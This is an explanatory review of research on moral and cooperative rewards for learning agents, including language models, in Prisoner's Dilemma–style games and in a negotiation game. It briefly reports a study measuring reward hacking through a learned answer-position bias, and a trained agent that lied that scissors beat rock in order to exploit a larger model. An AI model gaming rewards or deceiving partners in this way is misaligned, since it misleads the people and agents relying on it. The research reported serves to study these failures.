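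For episodes of two rounds, cooperating has an overall advantage of

b · variance − 2c

where b is the gain from a partner's cooperation and c the cost of cooperating. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so b has to be more than 8c. (The paper gives the limit as 4c, which does not match its own formula.) In the running Prisoner's Dilemma b is 2 and c is 1, so two rounds are far too few.

Longer episodes help cooperators because they can keep a good partner for longer. In a very long episode, an agent that always cooperates eventually finds another such agent and earns 3 per round. A defector draws a new partner every round and earns 2 + 2p on average, where p is the share of cooperators. In the running example, cooperation therefore earns more than defection as long as fewer than half the other agents cooperate. Above half, defection earns more because enough of a defector's new partners cooperate.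 Russell and colleagues similarly prove that a sufficiently varied population moves towards cooperation but never becomes fully cooperative.

Their learners have no moral reward, but the result suggests that a few committed utilitarian agents in a population of defectors would supply the variance that selfish agents need before cooperation can benefit them. In the 2024 experiment, this did not happen on a large scale. Agents made a new choice of partner each time and could not leave a defector who kept choosing them.

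Partner choice supports less cooperation when defectors can recognise individuals. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 selfish deep Q-learners choose partners in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up. When agents saw only a partner's last move, partner choice encouraged mutual cooperation. When they also saw who the partner was, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of games, because defectors learned to find the agents that cooperated unconditionally and avoid those that retaliated. Utilitarian agents in the running example would be ideal targets for such defectors because they cooperate with everyone. Showing the partner's last five or ten moves brought mutual cooperation back above 50%.

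Reputation systems spread information about agents' past behavior through the whole group, so agents can refuse to cooperate with a partner who has treated others badly. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* studies populations divided into a majority and a minority and finds that a defecting majority leads the minority to defect, but not vice versa. The social norm used to assign reputations can also produce cooperation that is unfair to one group, and independent learners reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the equilibrium analysis had suggested. Chiva Gil's *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes large and diverse populations as an unsolved challenge for the field.

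## Moral rewards for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began training with an empty table or a random network, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, probably including many accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer can still train it on the same reward formulas by treating its written reply as a move, because reinforcement learning needs only an action and a numerical reward.

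### Turning a reply into a reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model small enough to run on personal devices. Their training works as follows:

1. A program writes the game into a prompt. The prompt contains the payoff matrix, both players' last moves and the points they earned, and it asks the model to answer "action1" or "action2". The first means cooperate and the second means defect, but the prompt doesn't use those words or name the game, which makes it harder for the model to repeat a textbook answer.
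2. The model replies, and the program reads the reply as a move. Any other answer is illegal and costs the model 6 points.
3. The opponent moves, and the program looks up both payoffs and computes the moral reward.
4. After a few rounds, PPO adjusts the model's weights to make better-rewarded replies more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities helps it keep other abilities, such as writing coherent text.

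The payoffs were T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0. One reward was the model's own payoff, and another was both players' total payoff. A norm-based reward subtracted 3 points if the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and a combined reward applied that penalty to the model's own payoff. The table shows what each reply earns if the opponent repeats its last move.

| Opponent's move | Model's reply | Own payoff | Total payoff | Norm | Own payoff plus norm |
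|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating raises the total by 2 points in every round, compared with 1 point in the running example. The norm matters only after the opponent has cooperated. The combined reward favours copying the opponent's last move.

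The wording of the prompt conflicts with the moral rewards. The model has to say what it would do to achieve "the highest possible score in points", which most readers would take to mean its own score. Within a single round, defecting always maximizes that score, so a model that learns to cooperate also learns to disregard the goal stated in the prompt.

Each model trained on 1,000 batches, with five rounds per batch against tit for tat and three when two models learned together. Training changed add-on weights equal to about 5% of the model's parameters and fit on one graphics processor. Tennant and colleagues averaged five runs per reward. They excluded runs in which the model never produced a legal answer, which happened in about one in six early attempts.

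### Total payoff compared with a norm

Against tit for tat, the selfish model learned to defect almost every time. Tennant and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, which is true only if the player ignores later rounds. Always cooperating with tit for tat earns 3 points a round, while always defecting soon earns only 1, so cooperation is the better reply at any discount factor above 1/3. The model probably learned to defect because the training credits each reply only with the reward from its own round, which leaves out the points later lost to retaliation. The moral models presumably had the same short horizon, so a utilitarian model could not have learned to punish a defector to raise the total in later rounds.

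The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation, but more slowly than the norm-following model, which soon stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely. The norm-following model also came to cooperate with defectors, although cooperating and defecting both earn 0 in that case. Unlike a Q-table, which keeps a separate entry for each situation, a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding "action1" after one history probably made it more likely after others.

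The model with the combined reward cooperated in about half its moves and avoided defecting against cooperators. Copying the opponent's last move would produce the same result. When a player who does this meets tit for tat, both always cooperate if both start by cooperating, both always defect if both start by defecting, and otherwise they alternate. With random starting moves, the player cooperates half the time on average.

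When two models trained against each other, the selfish and norm-following models behaved much as before, while the utilitarian and combined models defected slightly more.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a moral reward can correct a model that is already selfish. They rewarded models for their own payoff for 500 batches, then switched to the norm-based reward or the total payoff for another 500. The models became more cooperative, but not as cooperative as models trained on a moral reward from the start, which had twice as long to learn from it. Rewards varied widely after the switch to the total payoff.

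In later tests, the retrained models played similarly to those trained only on moral rewards but scored worse by both moral standards. "Unlearning" here means changing the model's priorities, not removing its knowledge. The experiment did not test whether the retrained models would learn to defect faster than a new model if the selfish reward were restored.

### One policy for five games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and four games the models had not been trained on. The tests used new answer words ("action3" for cooperate and "action4" for defect) and an opponent that moved at random. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. In Defective Coordination, two "cooperators" get 1 each, two "defectors" get 4 each, and players who choose differently get nothing.

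The table shows the average total payoff per round against a random opponent, calculated from the payoffs in the study. The last column shows how far a model that always cooperates falls short of the highest possible total.

| Game | Model always cooperates | Model always defects | Highest possible total | Shortfall when always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10% |
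| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 31% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 | 88% |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in every game. It missed less of the possible total payoff in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, more in the other three games, and the most in Defective Coordination. A model that always cooperates would produce this pattern, so the differences come from the games, not from a change in the model's behaviour.

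Defective Coordination is the only one of the five games in which always cooperating does not maximise the expected total payoff against a random opponent. The model kept cooperating, forgoing three quarters of the total it could have expected. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is always best for the total, biased the model towards cooperation.

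In every game, the norm-following model hardly ever defected against a player who had just cooperated. After a defection, it usually defected too. This is better evidence of transfer, since the model responded to its opponent. But in Bach or Stravinsky and Defective Coordination, "cooperate" is just a label for the first action, so following the norm there has no moral content. The utilitarian model also followed the norm just as well, because an agent that always cooperates cannot break it.

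### Concern for the total or a habit?

The new answer words show that the utilitarian model had not just learned to write "action1", because it had never been rewarded for "action3". It may still have learned to choose whichever action has the lower number or comes first in the matrix, since "action3" had the lower number in the new pair and took the place of "action1" in the matrix. The matrix order was fixed, although the prompt's sentences listed the two actions in random order.

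Other controls point to such a habit. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original words but swapped their meanings, the models still gave the answers they had learned, so the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the matrix had a similar effect on the selfish models, which cooperated as often as they had previously defected. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

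When a prompt mentioned a game and the two actions but gave no payoffs, most models still picked one of the actions over 80% of the time, and the norm-following model strongly preferred "action3". A concern for total payoff cannot explain these choices, because the prompts contained no payoffs to add up.

Two results suggest that the models learned more than a fixed answer. When the prompt described the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in sentences instead of a matrix, the models chose much as they had before. In a story about flatmates deciding whether to clean, the choices were closer to random, but the moral models still tended to clean and the selfish one tended to wait for the other flatmate to do it. However, cleaning was still labelled "action3" in the story, so the label may have influenced these choices.

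Tennant and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the two words from the start of training. A selfish model still learned to defect, so the reward determined which word it learned to prefer. This shows that the training method works with either word, but not that the model understood why one word earned more. They also tried telling the untrained model to act on a moral principle, but it seldom gave a legal answer with or without the instruction, so this baseline can't be used to judge the value of training.

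Transfer to new tasks is weak evidence that a model has learned a value, because habits can transfer too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice mathematics with a bias towards option A. On unrelated general-knowledge questions, on which the models had not been trained, the smallest Qwen model chose A about 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after unbiased training. The probe was small and did not test moral values.

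*MoralReason* (2025) likewise objects that the training and test games in the 2025 study are too similar to establish generalisation, and that the study rewards answers but ignores the reasoning behind them. *MoralReason* instead applies reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning. A simpler improvement would be to vary the action labels, their order and the games during training, and to include games in which the action labelled "defect" raises the total payoff, so that no single label or position reliably earns the utilitarian reward.

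The tests also gave the model a record of only one previous round. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), a longer memory can reduce cooperation in language-model agents, so a policy that looks stable with one remembered round may not be stable with a full history.

### Summed rewards in a negotiation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested a utilitarian model against partners trained to pursue their own payoff. Unlike a random opponent, such partners can learn to exploit the model's weaknesses. The study used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model than Gemma2-2b-it, and Trust-and-Split, a game that requires conversation.

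Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message and then claim a number of coins. If their claims add up to more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. The players earn the highest combined score, 100 points per round, when the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, which gives each player an average of 50 points per round over many rounds.

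Piche and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a method that compares the result of each game with the average of other games that began under the same conditions. One set of models learned from its own payoff and another from the sum. A third set used Advantage Alignment, which replaces a player's usual learning signal, its advantage A₁, with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the added term. This resembles an altruism weight that changes during the game. If the player has done well in recent rounds, the weight on the partner's advantage is positive, and if it has done badly, the weight is negative.

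| Model trained with | Partner trained with | Model's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
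| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

The utilitarian models came close to the best possible result with each other but lost badly to selfish partners. They still did well by their own standard, because their total with a selfish partner, 68.1, is higher than the 55 that two selfish models produce. Exploited utilitarian agents also do well by this standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints likewise encouraged language models to cooperate but could make them easier to exploit.

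Advantage Alignment protected the model's own payoff but produced a lower total payoff than the summed reward did, whether the partner was selfish or utilitarian. With a mix of these partners, the model earns more under Advantage Alignment than under the summed reward when more than about 36% of them are selfish.

That comparison treats partners as fixed, but the case for reciprocity is stronger when partners learn. A new selfish learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. A second selfish learner was trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. It learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Instructions to play tit for tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or a similar game without messages.

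Advantage Alignment needs access to the partner's rewards during training. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down.

A designer can also train an agent by imitation instead of trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best choices under a selfish and a moral utility function, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them. The moral function comes from *homo moralis*, a model that in its standard form mixes an agent's own payoff with the payoff the agent would get if everyone acted as it does. With a weight of κ on that second payoff, greed and fear in the running Prisoner's Dilemma are both 1 − 2κ, so cooperation becomes dominant above κ = 1/2. Imitation requires the designer to solve each training example first and decide what the agent should believe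 about the other player.

### Explicit formulas or human preferences

Developers more often teach language models values through human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

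Tennant and colleagues argue that preference data are expensive, that the raters may not be representative and that their judgements are often inconsistent. The resulting values are also never written down. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of a reward model's values come from the language model it was built on, a problem that better raters would not solve.

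An explicit reward formula needs no raters, and anyone can check it before training. For instance, a critic can work out which payoffs would make a utilitarian reward favour one-sided exploitation. But knowing the formula does not guarantee knowing what the model has learned from it. The 2025 study explicitly rewarded total payoff, and only the tests with unfamiliar games and swapped words revealed how little the model's choices depended on that total.

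The main advantage of preference data is that people can compare replies on any subject. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reward designed for each environment, and a request to edit a letter, for example, has no payoff matrix. Human raters can also object to things that payoffs leave out, such as lying. In Trust-and-Split, a reward based on the total payoff penalises a lie about one's hand only if the lie leads to a worse division of the coins.

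Both methods raise the question of whose values to use. Preference data depend on who the raters are, and a formula depends on its designer's choices, such as using the sum rather than the product or setting the penalty at 3 points. The 2025 study did not train a model on human preferences in the same games, so it does not directly compare the two methods' results.

The two approaches can also work together. Gemma2-2b-it was trained to follow instructions before it received any moral reward. Tennant and colleagues propose training one agent on several moral rewards, or using agents with different moral rewards in Constitutional AI, a method in which models judge replies against written principles. These principles are as open to inspection as a formula and apply to many more situations, but a model has to interpret them.
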